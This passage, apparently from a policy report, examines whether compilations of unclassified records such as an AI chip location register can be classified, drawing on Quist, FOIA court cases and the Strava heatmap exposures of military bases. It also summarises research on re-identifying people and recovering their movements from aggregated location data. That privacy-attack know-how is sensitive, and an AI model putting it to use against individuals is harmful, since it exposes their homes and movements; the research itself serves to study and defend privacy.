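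The rule follows from an Energy Department principle that nobody may divide classified information into parts that are all unclassified. If a compilation reveals a secret, Quist reasoned, somebody probably made a mistake earlier. Classifiers should assume that every reader is an expert who knows everything already released on the subject, and should classify any item that would give such a reader the secret. This standard is very hard to meet when records arrive one at a time, because an official looking at the first of 1,500 shipping papers, for 64 chips, would have to foresee the other 1,499.

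The Defense Department took a different view. Under its 1982 regulation, compilations of unclassified items normally stayed unclassified, but in unusual circumstances a combination could provide an "added factor" that justified secrecy. One writer gave the example of items that become sensitive when associated with one another. Quist agreed that such associations can be secret but did not regard them as compilations, so this part of the disagreement was about terminology. Section 1.7(e) now combines the two positions. It permits classification by compilation but requires a new association or relationship.

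Quist and the Defense Department also disagreed about what to classify. If the total number of chips were secret, Quist's approach would require officials to classify many of the individual shipping records. Freight forwarders and buyers hold copies of those records, and few of their staff have security clearances. Under the Defense Department's approach, officials would classify only the merged file, and a rival that collected the individual records could rebuild it. Quist thought this kind of secrecy cost money, achieved little and made people take classification less seriously. A Defense Department committee led by former assistant secretary C. A. Coolidge had reached a similar conclusion in 1956, citing the classification of compiled unclassified data as an example of the department's attempt "to do the impossible".

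Quist suspected that the department held this view partly because it marked each paragraph of a document separately. A classifier who judges paragraphs in isolation can miss what they reveal together, and then needs a theory of compilation to correct the error. The Energy Department did not mark its nuclear documents this way, partly because its classifiers judged each paragraph in the context of the others. Quist admitted that this explanation was oversimplified, but it describes a real risk for a chip register, because rows are even easier to judge in isolation than paragraphs.

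Classifying the merged file makes more sense if a rival would find it hard to rebuild, but Quist did not think difficulty alone could justify secrecy. He accepted that officials sometimes classify technical results that a rival could reproduce, to make it spend the effort. A Manhattan Project guideline set the threshold for this at 15 person-years of work. He thought this reasoning applied to work that requires expertise, not to clerical work. He pointed out that most American courts refused to grant copyright just for the labour of gathering facts, and that a combination of well-known industrial processes becomes a trade secret only if someone has added an insight.

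The analogies to copyright and trade secret law are not very persuasive, because those laws deal with competitors' rights, while classification is supposed to deny an adversary an advantage. Being saved the work of compiling information can be such an advantage, though software is making it smaller. The Department of Defense now has officials consider whether a capability is "susceptible to data aggregation from artificial intelligence". Where it is, protecting the merged file delays an adversary less, and the case for protecting the individual pieces is stronger.

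### Whether zero damages add up to zero

Quist also argued that if releasing a Confidential item causes damage of 1 on some arbitrary scale, releasing an unclassified item causes damage of 0, by definition. The total for any number of unclassified items is still 0, so he concluded that a compilation of them should be unclassified.

The first problem is that releasing an unclassified item may cause a little damage, but not enough to justify classifying it. Suppose releasing each row of a chip register would cause damage of 0.004. No official would classify a single row, but 250 rows would reach the Confidential level of 1, even if their damages simply add up. The 1959 Atomic Energy Commission bulletin was about records like these.

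The second problem is that items can do more damage together than the sum of the damage they do separately. The Northfield invoice and the tender notice are harmless separately but not together. Quist could reply that somebody should have classified one of them. That may be good advice, but it restates the Energy Department's principle, and the arithmetic gives no further reason to accept it. Adding up zeros gives the right answer only if officials have already found and classified every item that could contribute to a harmful combination.

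In a footnote, Quist conceded that the argument might fail if officials had to weigh risks against benefits, because the risks of different items may add up in full while their benefits overlap. Suppose publishing any one of 100 site records has a risk of 1 and a benefit of 3, perhaps because it lets neighbours plan for the site's electricity demand. The benefit of publishing each record alone exceeds the risk. But if the benefits overlap so much that publishing all 100 has a total benefit of only 50, the total risk of 100 exceeds it.

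He used the same scale to ask whether many items at one level of secrecy should count as one item at the next. He set the damage from a Secret item at 100 and from a Top Secret item at 10,000. On that scale, 100 Confidential items equal one Secret item if they are really different. A hundred passwords to the same computer system would not count as a Secret item, because losing all of them is not much worse than losing one.

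Quist thought this rule was sound in theory. He acknowledged that the damage was hard to measure and that the ratio could as easily have been 10 as 100, but he accepted these problems because classifiers make rough judgements all the time. He rejected the rule because he thought it would be unworkable in practice. At the Energy Department, employees with an "L" clearance could see Confidential nuclear data but not Secret nuclear data. An L-cleared employee who read one report with 60 Confidential items and another with 50 would then know 110 items, and so would possess Secret information without permission. The security office would have to get the employee a higher clearance or penalise whoever had supplied the second report. Such cases would arise constantly.

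A licensing officer who handles one chip application after another may, after a few years, know as much as a register contains. Any rule that counts records must either apply to people's memories as well as to files, or ignore what people remember. The Department of Defense nevertheless allows officials to classify a compilation at a higher level than its items, and does not specify how many items that requires. Some Army guides did specify a number, such as the limit of five records that Victoria Ashby came across.

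### Four requests for lists

Judges had to consider compilations when people asked for them under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request records from federal agencies. An agency can refuse if it has properly classified the record. Quist describes four cases from 1976 to 1987.

*Florence v. Department of Defense* (1976) concerned indexes of the titles of military research reports. Some of the reports were classified, but the titles were not. The department had issued the indexes as unclassified for several years, then started classifying them because it believed the titles together revealed the direction of military research. The court ordered the department to release every unclassified entry. Since every title was unclassified, the order covered the whole list, and the department released the complete document. The court did not decide whether a compilation of unclassified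 titles could be secret.

The government won *Halperin v. National Security Council*, the 1978 case about the council's memoranda. The request covered every memorandum in two series since Richard Nixon took office on 20 January 1969. Zbigniew Brzezinski, then the national security adviser, said in an affidavit that the list would give other countries insight into the "focus and timing" of American concerns.

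Quist argued that this outcome fit his rule because the compiler had added substance by including the dates and listing the titles chronologically. His argument is hard to reconcile with his own definition, since the memoranda presumably had dates already and sorting a list by date takes no more expertise than alphabetizing it.

*Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982) concerned the records most like a chip register. A newspaper reporter asked for the Army's ratings of its 168 major combat units in four areas of resources, 672 ratings in all. An Army regulation stated that a single unit's ratings were unclassified. The Army replied that the regulation referred only to the raw data behind the ratings, and that in any case the full set was more sensitive than any one unit's ratings.

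The trial court ordered the Army to release the ratings. It noted that different people could get around the compilation problem by each requesting one unit's ratings. The Army had said under oath that it would have noticed such an attempt very early and refused the requests. This kind of monitoring resembles the alarm that database designers discussed for users who ask for too many records.

The appeals court reversed the decision. Three generals had sworn that the Army had always treated the ratings as classified, and the judges gave great deference to the Army's interpretation of its own regulation. They also accepted the argument about an added factor. Quist was not convinced that anything had been added, because the supposed factor was the Army's combat potential, which anyone could work out from the individual ratings. If an "added factor" can be something a reader works out from the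 items together, the phrase is another name for the mosaic effect.

Immediately after refusing the reporter's request, the Army changed its regulation so that even a single unit's ratings were Confidential. That was the solution Quist recommended, and it was practical because the Army produced all the ratings itself. The Defense Department also asked for the 1982 executive order to cover "vulnerabilities or capabilities", partly to firm up the basis for classifying information on Army units' readiness. The current order still has this category, and officials would probably rely on it to classify a chip register.

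*American Friends Service Committee v. Department of Defense* (1987) concerned the bulletins that the indexes in *Florence* accompanied. A trial court ruled that the department had properly classified the bulletins. The appeals court accepted classification by compilation, which it called classification in context, but sent the case back for more findings of fact, particularly on whether a significant number of the entries also appeared in a catalogue available in public libraries. This is a question of added disclosure, and a judge considering a chip register could similarly ask how many of its sites are already on public maps.

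By the time the case returned to the trial court, the department had replaced the bulletins with a publication that left out some of the information. The Committee argued that this showed the department could separate the sensitive parts of the old bulletins from the rest, and it asked for the rest. The court refused without filing a written opinion, so Quist learned of this from the Committee's lawyer.

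The judges in these cases had to decide whether officials could reasonably predict harm, not whether harm had occurred. Quist's account does not show whether a foreign analyst learned anything from the titles released in 1976.

### The mosaic argument in court

Judges have also used the idea of a mosaic in cases where nobody had asked for a list. In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), the government sought to review the writings of Victor Marchetti, a former CIA officer. The judges reasoned that a fact may seem trivial to an outsider but be very important to someone with "a broad view of the scene". In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), opponents of the Vietnam War sued over alleged interception of their communications, and the government refused to confirm or deny the interception. The court accepted the refusal and described modern intelligence work as "more akin to the construction of a mosaic"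 than to cloak-and-dagger operations.

The Supreme Court repeated the language from *Marchetti* in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). Two people had requested the names of the researchers and institutions that took part in MKULTRA, a CIA research programme on controlling human behaviour. The Court allowed the agency to withhold the names of the institutions as well as the researchers, because a knowledgeable observer might use an institution's name to identify the researcher who had worked there. The Court relied on a statute that protects intelligence sources, not on the classification order, so the case supports the reasoning behind section 1.7(e) but does not interpret that section or its earlier versions.

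In all three cases, the government used the mosaic argument to protect individual pieces of information. Section 1.7(e) instead protects the compilation and leaves the pieces unclassified. Quist quotes *Marchetti* and *Halkin* to support his own position, because they suggest that a classifier should judge each item as a well-informed adversary would. An agency could use the mosaic argument to withhold a single row of a chip register, such as the name of the tenant in one hall, even if it had never classified the register.

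The legal scholar David Pozen criticised this flexibility in a 2005 article in the *Yale Law Journal*. He accepted that adversaries combine scraps of information, but argued that agencies' claims about mosaics are hard to disprove and invite overuse. If an agency argues that the tenant's name could complete a rival's picture, a judge cannot check this without knowing what else the rival has. If the name comes out and no harm follows, the agency can reply that the rival has not yet found the other pieces. The agency could make the same argument about almost any record. The Federation of American Scientists similarly warned that classification by compilation is open to misuse because it is even more subjective than ordinary classification.

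The argument for deferring to agencies is that judges see one request at a time, while intelligence officers see many and know more about what rivals are looking for. Wrongly releasing a document is also harder to correct than wrongly withholding it, because an agency can release a document later but cannot take it back once a rival has read it. This argument is stronger for a register of military clusters than for ten-year-old shipping records, which a rival could hardly use.

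Deference to agencies is riskier because no other body corrects their mistakes quickly. People who hold classified information can challenge its status, members of the public can request a review, and an appeals panel makes the final decision unless an agency takes the matter to the president. According to ISOO, the panel had more than 1,200 appeals waiting in August 2026, more than half of which had reached it because agencies missed their own deadlines.

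Judges can test some parts of a mosaic claim without expertise in intelligence. They can check whether the pieces are in a public library, as the appeals court wanted to do in 1987, or whether a scrambled list would be safe, a question the court in *Halperin* left open. They can also require the agency to describe what the pieces would reveal together. An agency that withheld a chip register because it would reveal "capabilities" would have explained very little. If the agency argued that the register would reveal which four sites could together train a large model for the military, a judge could at least check whether the requested rows related to those sites.

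### Whether the rule reaches a chip register

A central register kept by BIS would satisfy the condition about ownership and control, because the government would have produced it. Information meets this condition if the government owns it, produced it or controls it, so a file that officials assembled themselves can qualify wherever the original papers are. Quist argued that compilations of unclassified items generally fail the condition because the government does not control items that it leaves in unlocked cabinets, but his argument leaves out ownership and production.

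Nvidia collects the data in its Fleet Intelligence database for itself and its customers, and the US government does not appear to own or control any of it. Officials therefore probably could not classify the database, even if it revealed more than anything BIS holds. If BIS obtained a copy during an inspection, it would control that copy and might be able to classify it. The original would remain on Nvidia's servers, where staff without security clearances could still use it.

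The reports required by the November rule fall between these cases. Companies will compile them because the government demands them, so they are arguably information produced for the government. The argument is weaker for the customer lists from which companies draw the reports, because those lists also serve ordinary business purposes. If the Chip Security Act passes and Commerce chooses to make chipmakers keep location records, the same question will arise on a larger scale. None of the four cases helps answer it, because in each the agency had compiled the list itself.

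Nuclear secrets fall under a different law, the Atomic Energy Act. Quist notes that the Act's category for information about nuclear weapons and related subjects, called Restricted Data, does not explicitly require the government to own or control the information. He adds that classifying such information would generally be futile if the government could not control its spread. Congress could write a similar law for compute monitoring data, but the same objection would apply to a database that a company runs in many countries and shares with its customers.

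Data from other governments have stronger protection. Under the executive order, officials presume that unauthorised disclosure of foreign government information damages national security. If Malaysia gave the US government its figures on chip imports and power use in confidence, US officials could protect them without having to show what the figures would reveal in combination, though Malaysia could still publish them.

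The order also limits the reasons for secrecy and how long it lasts. Officials may not classify information to restrain competition, so a cloud company's wish to hide its fleet from rivals would not justify classification. They must set a date or event for declassification, normally within ten years and almost always within 25. Ten years may be too long for a list of chip locations, since operators replace their chips well before then, but the owners and sites may remain sensitive for longer.

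An agency may classify a record such as the register even after somebody has requested it, provided that the agency has never officially released it and a senior official takes part in the decision. Once an agency has released a declassified record, it can restore the classification only if it can recover the information without drawing undue attention to it. For online material, the Code of Federal Regulations requires officials to consider how often people have accessed it and whether anyone has copied it. A chip register that had been on a public website for a month would almost certainly fail that test.

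## The Strava heatmap and later fitness-app exposures

Strava's app lets people record their runs and bike rides by GPS. On 1 November 2017 the company published a world map of its users' exercise, and nearly three months passed before anyone publicly pointed out that it showed military bases. The case matters for chip records because the map exposed the bases even though it showed only combined activity, without names.

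### What Strava published

Strava said in a press release, reprinted in Vital MTB's *Strava Shows Their Multi-Discipline Global Heat Map*, that the map featured more than a billion activities, six times as much data as its 2015 version. The activities covered nearly 17 billion miles and more than 200,000 years of exercise. Each activity appeared as a line, and routes became brighter the more often people used them, according to Cycling Weekly's *Strava's global heatmap highlights locations of sensitive military bases through personnel's activities*. Strava left out activities marked as private and "privacy zones" set up by users, who could also opt out of the map entirely.

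News reports gave conflicting figures for the amount of data. The tweet that made the map famous mentioned 13 trillion GPS points, and several outlets reprinted that number. The World's *Recent discovery on Strava heat map points out the ease of leaking* (2018) took its figures from Strava's own article about the map, which listed three trillion pairs of coordinates, each a position that a device recorded, and 13 trillion "rasterized pixels". Rasterizing turns the lines between positions into pixels, and one line can fill several of them. The tweet apparently gave the number of pixels as the number of positions. The smaller figure also fits better with the 200,000 years in the press release, which is about 6.3 trillion seconds. Three trillion positions would mean one every two seconds, while 13 trillion would mean two every second, which is faster than most fitness watches record.

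The brightness of each pixel depended on how many activities had crossed it. In New York's Central Park, a pixel could combine so many activities that no single runner's route was visible, while on a remote base it might show only one. *How to Use and Interpret Data from Strava's Activity Map*, a guide by the open-source investigation group Bellingcat, notes that a single soldier's patrol path would appear on the same map as the millions of jogs in the park.

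### What people found

Nathan Ruser, a student of international security at the Australian National University, tweeted on 27 January 2018 that US bases were "clearly identifiable and mappable" on the Strava heatmap. *The Strava Heat Map and the End of Secrets* (Hsu, 2018) describes his screenshots, which seemed to show American forward operating bases in Afghanistan, Turkish patrols in Syria and a guard patrol in the Russian area of operations there. Other people compared the map with Google Maps and old news reports, and pointed out a French base in Niger, an Italian base in Djibouti and suspected CIA sites. Shephard Media's *Exercise tracking map highlights deployed troops' location* reports that the map showed well-known bases in Iraq, such as Taji and Al-Asad, in detail, along with smaller sites and stretches of road between them.

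Some researchers used the map to search for bases they did not know about. DFRLab's *Data and Defense* explains that soldiers who could not leave a base tended to run the same loop every day, which left a bright circle or rectangle in an otherwise empty area. The researchers found this pattern at a building complex in Vladikavkaz, in southern Russia, that maps did not mark as military. They suggested using satellite images to examine such places further.

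People soon found names as well, on Strava's leaderboards rather than the heatmap. Strava lets users compare their times on stretches of road called segments, and each segment's leaderboard showed who had run it and when. *Strava suggests military users 'opt out' of heatmap as row deepens*, a Guardian article archived by News Sniffer, describes a 600-metre segment outside an airbase in Afghanistan. Its leaderboard gave the full names of more than 50 service members, one of whom had set his best time a week before Ruser's tweet. An activist, Paul Dietrich, claimed to have used public Strava data to follow a French soldier from a deployment abroad to his home.

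Jeffrey Lewis, a nonproliferation expert at the Middlebury Institute, told Reuters that "the heat map is not the problem", according to road.cc's *Strava tweaks Global Heatmap feature in response to military security concerns*. He was more concerned about the names and dates in the underlying records. But the heatmap showed people which few of the billion activities recorded by Strava's users were worth looking up.

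### How Strava and the Pentagon responded

Strava's chief executive, James Quarles, acknowledged on 29 January that soldiers and aid workers might have shared their location "in areas without other activity density". The Pentagon said the same day that it was reviewing the matter (DW, *Running app too revealing?*, 2018). In February, two senators wrote to Quarles, objecting that readers could easily identify individual users by cross-referencing the anonymous map with other public information (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Sens. Coons, Flake press Strava CEO on privacy, data-security failures*, 2018).

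In March, Strava restricted street-level detail to people with an account and began refreshing the map every month, which removed activities that users had since made private. Cycling Weekly's *Strava updates heatmap that revealed locations of military bases* reported that the company also hid little-used routes until several users had recorded them. Strava did not say how many users were needed, according to OODA Loop.

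The account requirement did little, since anyone could sign up. Hiding little-used routes was more useful, because it would remove the track of a lone guard walking round a missile site. But a loop run by fifty soldiers at a base would stay visible under almost any such rule, because the rule protects individuals rather than groups. Differential privacy has the same weakness when an agency treats each chip as one record and the secret is a cluster of 10,000 chips.

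The Pentagon tried to stop the data from being created. On 3 August, Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan prohibited personnel from using location features on personal or government devices in "operational areas" (Bertuca, *DOD bans geolocation apps in operational areas*, 2018). Soldiers could keep their fitness trackers if they turned those features off. Commanders could make exceptions only after a thorough risk assessment (U.S. Department of Defense, *New Policy Prohibits GPS Tracking in Deployed Settings*, 2018).

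### Why the bases stood out

The bases were visible because almost nobody else nearby used the app. Fortune (2018) noted that North America and Europe had so much activity that it was hard to analyse by eye, while in some other places only soldiers and aid workers were likely to be wearing expensive fitness trackers. In the Yemeni port of Aden, the only noticeable activity was at the reported site of a Patriot missile battery.

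If 30 soldiers each record three runs a week for two years, they produce 9,360 activities, fewer than one in 100,000 of those on the map. In a valley where nobody else uses Strava, every line on the map is theirs. In a city with 30,000 other users who run just as often, they account for about 0.1% of the activity, and nothing marks their lines as military. A few thousand local joggers would hide the base in the valley quite well, while another hundred million runs in London would not make it any easier or harder to find. More records from the same area can therefore reduce what the map discloses, unlike shipping papers, which add up to a total.

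The contrast can also come from something the reader already knows. In *Militaries Race to Cover their Tracks in Light of Strava Scandal*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Ruser gave the example of the main US Army base in Seoul. Although the surrounding city is crowded, civilians cannot freely enter the base, so anyone who knows where the fence is can assume that the tracks inside it are military.

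The method also misses bases. Bellingcat found that the map showed only a little activity at the Kuzminsky firing range, one of the largest Russian camps on the Ukrainian border, although thousands of soldiers had passed through it in three years. Even fairly small American bases were visible. Tobias Schneider, a security analyst, saw the same pattern in Syria, where US bases were bright, known Russian positions were faint and Iranian bases did not stand out, according to Inquirer's *Exercise app reveals sensitive military sites, movement*. The map measured how popular Strava was with each country's soldiers as much as how many soldiers there were, so a dark area was not necessarily empty.

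Some bright spots on the map were not military bases. A geometric pattern in the Nevada desert was Burning Man, an annual festival. Activity also appeared in the Atlantic Ocean at zero degrees latitude and longitude, presumably because users had faked their location. Anyone could easily correct these mistakes with satellite images or a news search, so the map worked best as a list of places to check.

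### What was new

Most of the locations were already public. Bellingcat called them open secrets and said local reports had revealed most, if not all, of them. Taiwan's missile command headquarters, which Lewis found on the map, had been known since local reporters investigated missile trucks disguised as delivery vehicles. An analyst had identified a suspected CIA site in Djibouti a week before Strava published the map, according to road.cc. Ewan Lawson of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, said in RUSI's *Fitness tracking app gives away military base locations* (2018) that anyone interested in such places would already have had a fairly good idea where they were.

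Ruser disagreed, and wrote that the map showed detailed layouts of bases whose existence the US government had never publicly admitted. Both claims can be true, since a local newspaper may report on a base that the government refuses to discuss. Such reports matter more than the lack of official acknowledgement when judging how much the map newly disclosed.

The layouts and routes were more often new information. FlowingData's *Secret army bases seen in public fitness tracking map* quotes a Guardian passage about a large base that did not appear in the satellite views of Google Maps or Apple Maps, although its internal layout was clear on Strava. Routes outside a base could help somebody plan an ambush because they showed which roads soldiers used regularly, which a satellite image does not show.

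The map showed where people exercised, not where they worked or slept, so Ruser went too far in also believing that it identified which buildings held the most people and would make the most important targets. At Khmeimim, a Russian airbase in Syria, DFRLab found most of the movement in one corner, but most of the people may have worked or slept elsewhere on the base. The map also combined all activity up to September 2017, so a base that had closed in the spring might have looked the same as one still in use.

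### Later cases

Later investigators mostly used individual profiles and workouts instead of the heatmap. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, lists several of these investigations. In 2020, Nick Waters of Bellingcat identified 14 members of the SAS, a British special forces unit, at their base in Hereford. In 2022, the Israeli group FakeReporter revealed a security breach that exposed 100 people at six secret Israeli bases. In 2024, the French newspaper *Le Monde* followed President Emmanuel Macron's movements through workouts his bodyguards had published while travelling with him, according to *Your Fitness App Is Broadcasting Your Location. Here's How to Stop It*.

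In March 2026, *Le Monde* located the aircraft carrier *Charles de Gaulle* because a naval officer had recorded a 36-minute run on its deck and his profile was public. France had already announced that the ship was going to the Mediterranean, but its exact position, north-west of Cyprus and about 100 kilometres from the Turkish coast, was not public, as the5krunner's *Strava* (2026) explains. A satellite image taken 90 minutes later confirmed the position. Anyone who knew that the runner served on the carrier could locate it from this one workout, so the exposure came from linking two facts and did not require a large amount of data.

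In April, the British newspaper *The i Paper* used public Strava profiles to identify 519 military personnel at sites including the command headquarters at Northwood and the missile-warning station at RAF Fylingdales, according to the5krunner's *Strava Exposes 519 UK Military Personnel at Nuclear Bases* (2026). LBC reported that 110 people had used the app since January while running at Faslane, the base for Britain's nuclear submarines. Faslane's location was already public, but the profiles added a list of people whom a foreign intelligence service could approach or blackmail.

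*Sky News* published the largest of these investigations in August 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran. More than seven years after Shanahan's order, it found more than 1,300 users who had recorded workouts at military sites in US Central Command's region (Slayton, 2026, *US bases, troops are once again being exposed by Strava*). The command had told troops in December 2025 to disable location services when they did not need them, and it moved to its strictest level of restrictions when the war began in February.

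Besides looking up names, the *Sky News* journalists combined individual workouts into totals, which showed routines and changes over time. At the US naval base in Bahrain, the data reflected the evacuation of personnel to hotels and apartment buildings before Iran's retaliatory strikes. At Muwaffaq Salti, an airbase in Jordan, running stopped in March and resumed in April. *„Sky News“: sporto programėlė Iranui atskleidžia JAV karių judėjimą*, published by the Lithuanian news site Diena.lt, reports that 76% of the runs recorded after that started or ended near a barracks in the eastern part of the base. Iran struck that barracks on 17 July and killed three soldiers.

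### Exposure and harm

The strike comes closer to documented harm than any of the other cases, but nobody has shown that Iran used the data. *Sky News* said only that the workouts could have been useful in planning the attack. Satellites can photograph a barracks, but the workouts might have shown that people had moved back in. Iran could also have learned this in other ways. The *Financial Times* reported claims that Iran had tracked American phones through telephone networks, and a US official denied that location tracking played a major role in the attacks, according to *L'Orient Today*. To judge whether the workouts mattered, one would at least need to know whether Iran was more likely to strike places where soldiers published their runs than similar places where they did not.

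There was even less evidence of harm from the original heatmap. Hsu found none in January 2018, and Strava said in March that it knew of no attacks connected with the heatmap. Hsu does describe a 2007 case in which insurgents in Iraq used geotagged photographs to find and destroy four American helicopters. This shows that an enemy will act on location data, but the insurgents did not need to combine thousands of records.

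The lack of documented harm is weak evidence of safety, because attackers rarely explain how they chose a target. The known exposures are also only the ones that journalists and researchers noticed and chose to publish, usually involving a popular app and a base that readers would recognise. The heatmap was online for 87 days before Ruser's tweet, and an intelligence service that spotted the bases in November would have had good reason to keep quiet. Failed searches also go unpublished, so the cases cannot be used to estimate how often a map like this would reveal a particular site.

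### What carries over to chips

If a government published the number of AI chips in each district, without names, a cluster of 10,000 chips in a mountain district with no other data centres would stand out among districts with zero. A rival would then need to find only one large building with a heavy-duty power supply. In a district with 60 data centres and a million chips, the same cluster would add 1% to the total, and a reader could not pick it out. This is an inference from the Strava heatmap, and no known study has tested it on chip counts.

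Making the map coarser may not hide the isolated cluster. If the government merges the mountain district with three empty neighbours, the total is still 10,000 and belongs to one site, although the rival has a larger area to search. Merging it with the busy district would hide it much better. The government could also withhold the figure for any district with fewer than three operators, much as Strava hid little-used routes. On Strava's map, a hidden route looks the same as a road nobody has run on. But a statistical table usually marks a withheld figure with a symbol, so readers can tell that the district is not empty.

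A dense district does not hide a cluster of chips if something else sets it apart, as the fence did in Seoul. For example, a separate figure for government-owned chips in the district could reveal a military cluster that the overall total hides. The position of the *Charles de Gaulle* was out of date within hours, but data centres, like bases, rarely move, so a map of chip locations might still be a good guide to the sites several years later.

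A chip register would also have different blind spots from Strava's map. Soldiers appeared on the map by choice or carelessness, but the law would require most law-abiding chip owners to register. Smugglers would try to stay off the register, and a government might leave out its own most sensitive sites. A rival that relied only on the register could miss these hidden clusters, just as a reader of the heatmap could miss the camp at Kuzminsky.

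## Experiments on aggregated location and usage data

In an experiment, researchers start with the true records, blur or combine them, and check how much they can recover, so they can count failures as well as successes. That isn't possible for the Strava heatmap, because nobody knows how many bases it failed to reveal. Nearly all of these experiments concern people's movements or census answers, so any lesson for chip records is an inference.

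### How few points single out a person

De Montjoye and colleagues (2013), in *Unique in the Crowd*, studied 15 months of phone records from 1.5 million people. The records showed which antenna each phone had used and in which hour, but contained no names. The researchers picked a few of these hour-and-antenna pairs at random from one person's records and checked whether anyone else's records contained all of them. Four pairs were enough to single out 95% of people.

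*Mobile Network Data for Public Health* describes this result as identifying users with 95% accuracy, which overstates it, because a unique trace remains anonymous until somebody links it to a person. Making that link is sometimes easy. According to *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data*, people could track celebrities in a published set of New York taxi records because cab numbers are often visible in paparazzi photographs. *Mobile Network Data for Public Health* also mentions a harder test that used only the two antennas each person used most, probably those near home and work. These could identify at most 35% of a network's users.

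Making the records coarser added little privacy. De Montjoye and colleagues found that uniqueness fell roughly as the tenth root of the resolution, so making records ten times coarser in place or time would lower uniqueness by only about a fifth. A rival could make up for that by learning a few more points.

Including more people in a location dataset does not eliminate the risk of re-identification. In *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) used hourly positions accurate to about a square kilometre. Their lowest estimate of the risk was 22%, while the United Nations' Centre for Humanitarian Data accepts 5%.

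### Recovering paths from counts

Those datasets had a separate row for each person. Phone companies responded to such findings by publishing only counts, such as the number of people near each antenna in each half hour. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Trajectory Recovery From Ash*, tested whether counts hide individual paths. They had one week of records for 100,000 customers of a Chinese mobile operator and two weeks for 15,500 users of a phone app, all in one large city. They reduced both sets to counts and tried to rebuild each person's path from the counts alone.

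Their method relied on most people staying in one place at night, moving in roughly the same direction when they travel, and doing similar things from one day to the next. For each half hour, an algorithm linked old positions to new ones in the way that best fitted these habits overall. The rebuilt paths had the correct location at the correct time for 73% of points in the operator's data and 91% in the app's.

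Part of that success reflects how little the app users moved. They spent 76% of their time near a single antenna, so guessing that they never left it would be right about three times out of four. The operator's customers spent only 36% of their time near one antenna, so the 73% accuracy for them is more impressive than the 91% for app users. The scoring was also generous, because it paired each rebuilt path with the most similar true path still available. A real attacker would not know which path belonged to whom, although over 95% of the rebuilt paths could be told apart by their two most frequent places.

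Xu and colleagues then varied the detail in the operator's data:

| Change to the data | Points recovered correctly | Paths distinguishable by their two main places |
|---|---|---|
| From antenna sectors to districts of about 100 base stations | Rose from 73% to 89% | Fell from 95% to 62% |
| From half-hour to three-hour periods | Rose from 73% to 82% | Rose from 95% to 98% |
| From 1,000 to 100,000 people | Fell from 99% to about 50% | Stayed above 85% |

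Accuracy rose with larger districts because it is easier to guess somebody's district than their street. But the snooper learned less from each correct guess and had more trouble telling people apart. Longer time periods gave no protection by either measure. Larger groups did reduce accuracy, but the paper's figure of 50% for 100,000 people does not match the 73% it gives elsewhere for what appears to be the same dataset, and the paper does not explain the difference.

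Nobody else could check these results, because the data were private and the paper gave few details of the code. In *Demystifying Trajectory Recovery From Ash*, D'Silva, Shahi and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the method, ran it on public data, and called the earlier figures "over-exaggerated". The original method recovered at most 41% of points, for a group of 38 people in Beijing. Their improved version reached 54% for a group of 37 people and 32% for 197 taxis in Porto, Portugal.

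The comparison is slightly unfair to Xu's team. The Beijing volunteers recorded their movements at different times, so D'Silva and colleagues shifted the recordings to a common start date and filled gaps by repeating the last known place. Taxis also don't return to the same place every night or make regular commutes. Even so, Xu's team reported 99% accuracy for 1,000 people, and a group of 38 should be easier. The method seems to work well on complete records of people with regular habits and much less well on patchy records.

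### Detecting whether one person is in the total

A snooper may only want to know whether a particular person contributed to a total. If the total covers patients with a certain disease, for example, the answer reveals a diagnosis. Pyrgelis, Troncoso and De Cristofaro (2017), in *Knock Knock, Who's There?*, tested whether a snooper could find this out, using data from the 10,000 busiest travel cards in London in March 2010 and from 534 San Francisco taxis. The released totals were hourly counts of people at each station or of taxis in each part of the city.

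For each of 150 commuters and 150 taxis, the researchers trained software on totals that included that commuter or taxi and totals that did not, then had it classify new totals. They scored the software by the probability that it would rank a total that included the target above one that did not. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

The results for commuters depended on the size of the group and on what the snooper already knew. These are approximate averages, using the best software for each person, except in the last column, which gives the best single program:

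| Commuters in the group | Snooper knows where some people went, including the target | Snooper has past totals for other groups | Snooper has past totals for the same groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.84 | At least 0.80 | Over 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| 9,500 | Not tested | 0.61 | 0.99 |

In the first two situations, a group of 1,000 hid most people fairly well. In the third, even a group of 9,500 commuters gave almost no protection, because the same people travelled in much the same way the following week. Taxis, which go wherever their passengers want, were much harder to detect. With past totals for the same groups of 500 taxis, the best program scored only 0.57.

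Releases that covered less time also revealed less. When the snooper had past totals for groups of 1,000 commuters, the score was about 0.99 with a week of data, 0.97 with one Monday and 0.91 with eight hours of a Monday. For Saturday, it was 0.80 with the whole day and 0.72 with eight hours, presumably because people's weekends are less regular. Shortening a release is different from using longer time periods for the totals within it, which did not help against path recovery.

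Pyrgelis and colleagues also measured how much accuracy the publisher would lose by adding noise under differential privacy. They gave the snooper perfect knowledge of the groups' true totals and let it practise on noisy ones. With ε = 1 and a commuter's whole week treated as one record, the standard method made the counts useless, with an average error of 82 times the true value. A method designed for data over time cut the average error to 70% and still removed most of the snooper's advantage over guessing. At ε = 10, the same method had an error of 3% but removed only about a fifth of the advantage.

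Few snoopers probably have thousands of other people's travel records to practise on. *A Zero Auxiliary Knowledge Membership Inference Attack on Aggregate Location Data* (Guan, Cretu and colleagues, 2024) removed the need for them by generating artificial travellers from the published totals. Its method scored 0.99 for groups of 1,000 on phone records and on Twitter data from Milan. An improved version of the 2017 method did equally well, so the fairly reassuring 0.63 in the table probably reflects the software and data of the time as much as the size of the group.

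Noise that treated each visit as a separate record helped little, and both methods still scored over 0.9 at ε = 1. When the snooper knew only a random tenth of the target's visits, the score on the phone records was 0.84. Guan and colleagues concluded that the noise has to cover everything a person does over at least a day.

### Finding homes on the Strava heatmap

Childs, Nolting and Das (2023), in *Heat Marks the Spot*, studied Strava's heatmap after the company had begun hiding little-used routes. They collected 491,463 images of the map in Arkansas, Ohio and North Carolina, and used software to identify 143,799 places where activity seemed to start at a house. Separately, they matched 11,165 Strava users to addresses in public voter records, and checked how many lived within 100 metres of one of those places.

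The success rate was 31.7%, or 37.5% for users who had posted at least an average number of activities, and it rose with the number of activities. The researchers checked 20 of the matches by hand and found a clear trace at the house for 17. One of the other three users lived near a trail, and another had a neighbour who was producing the activity.

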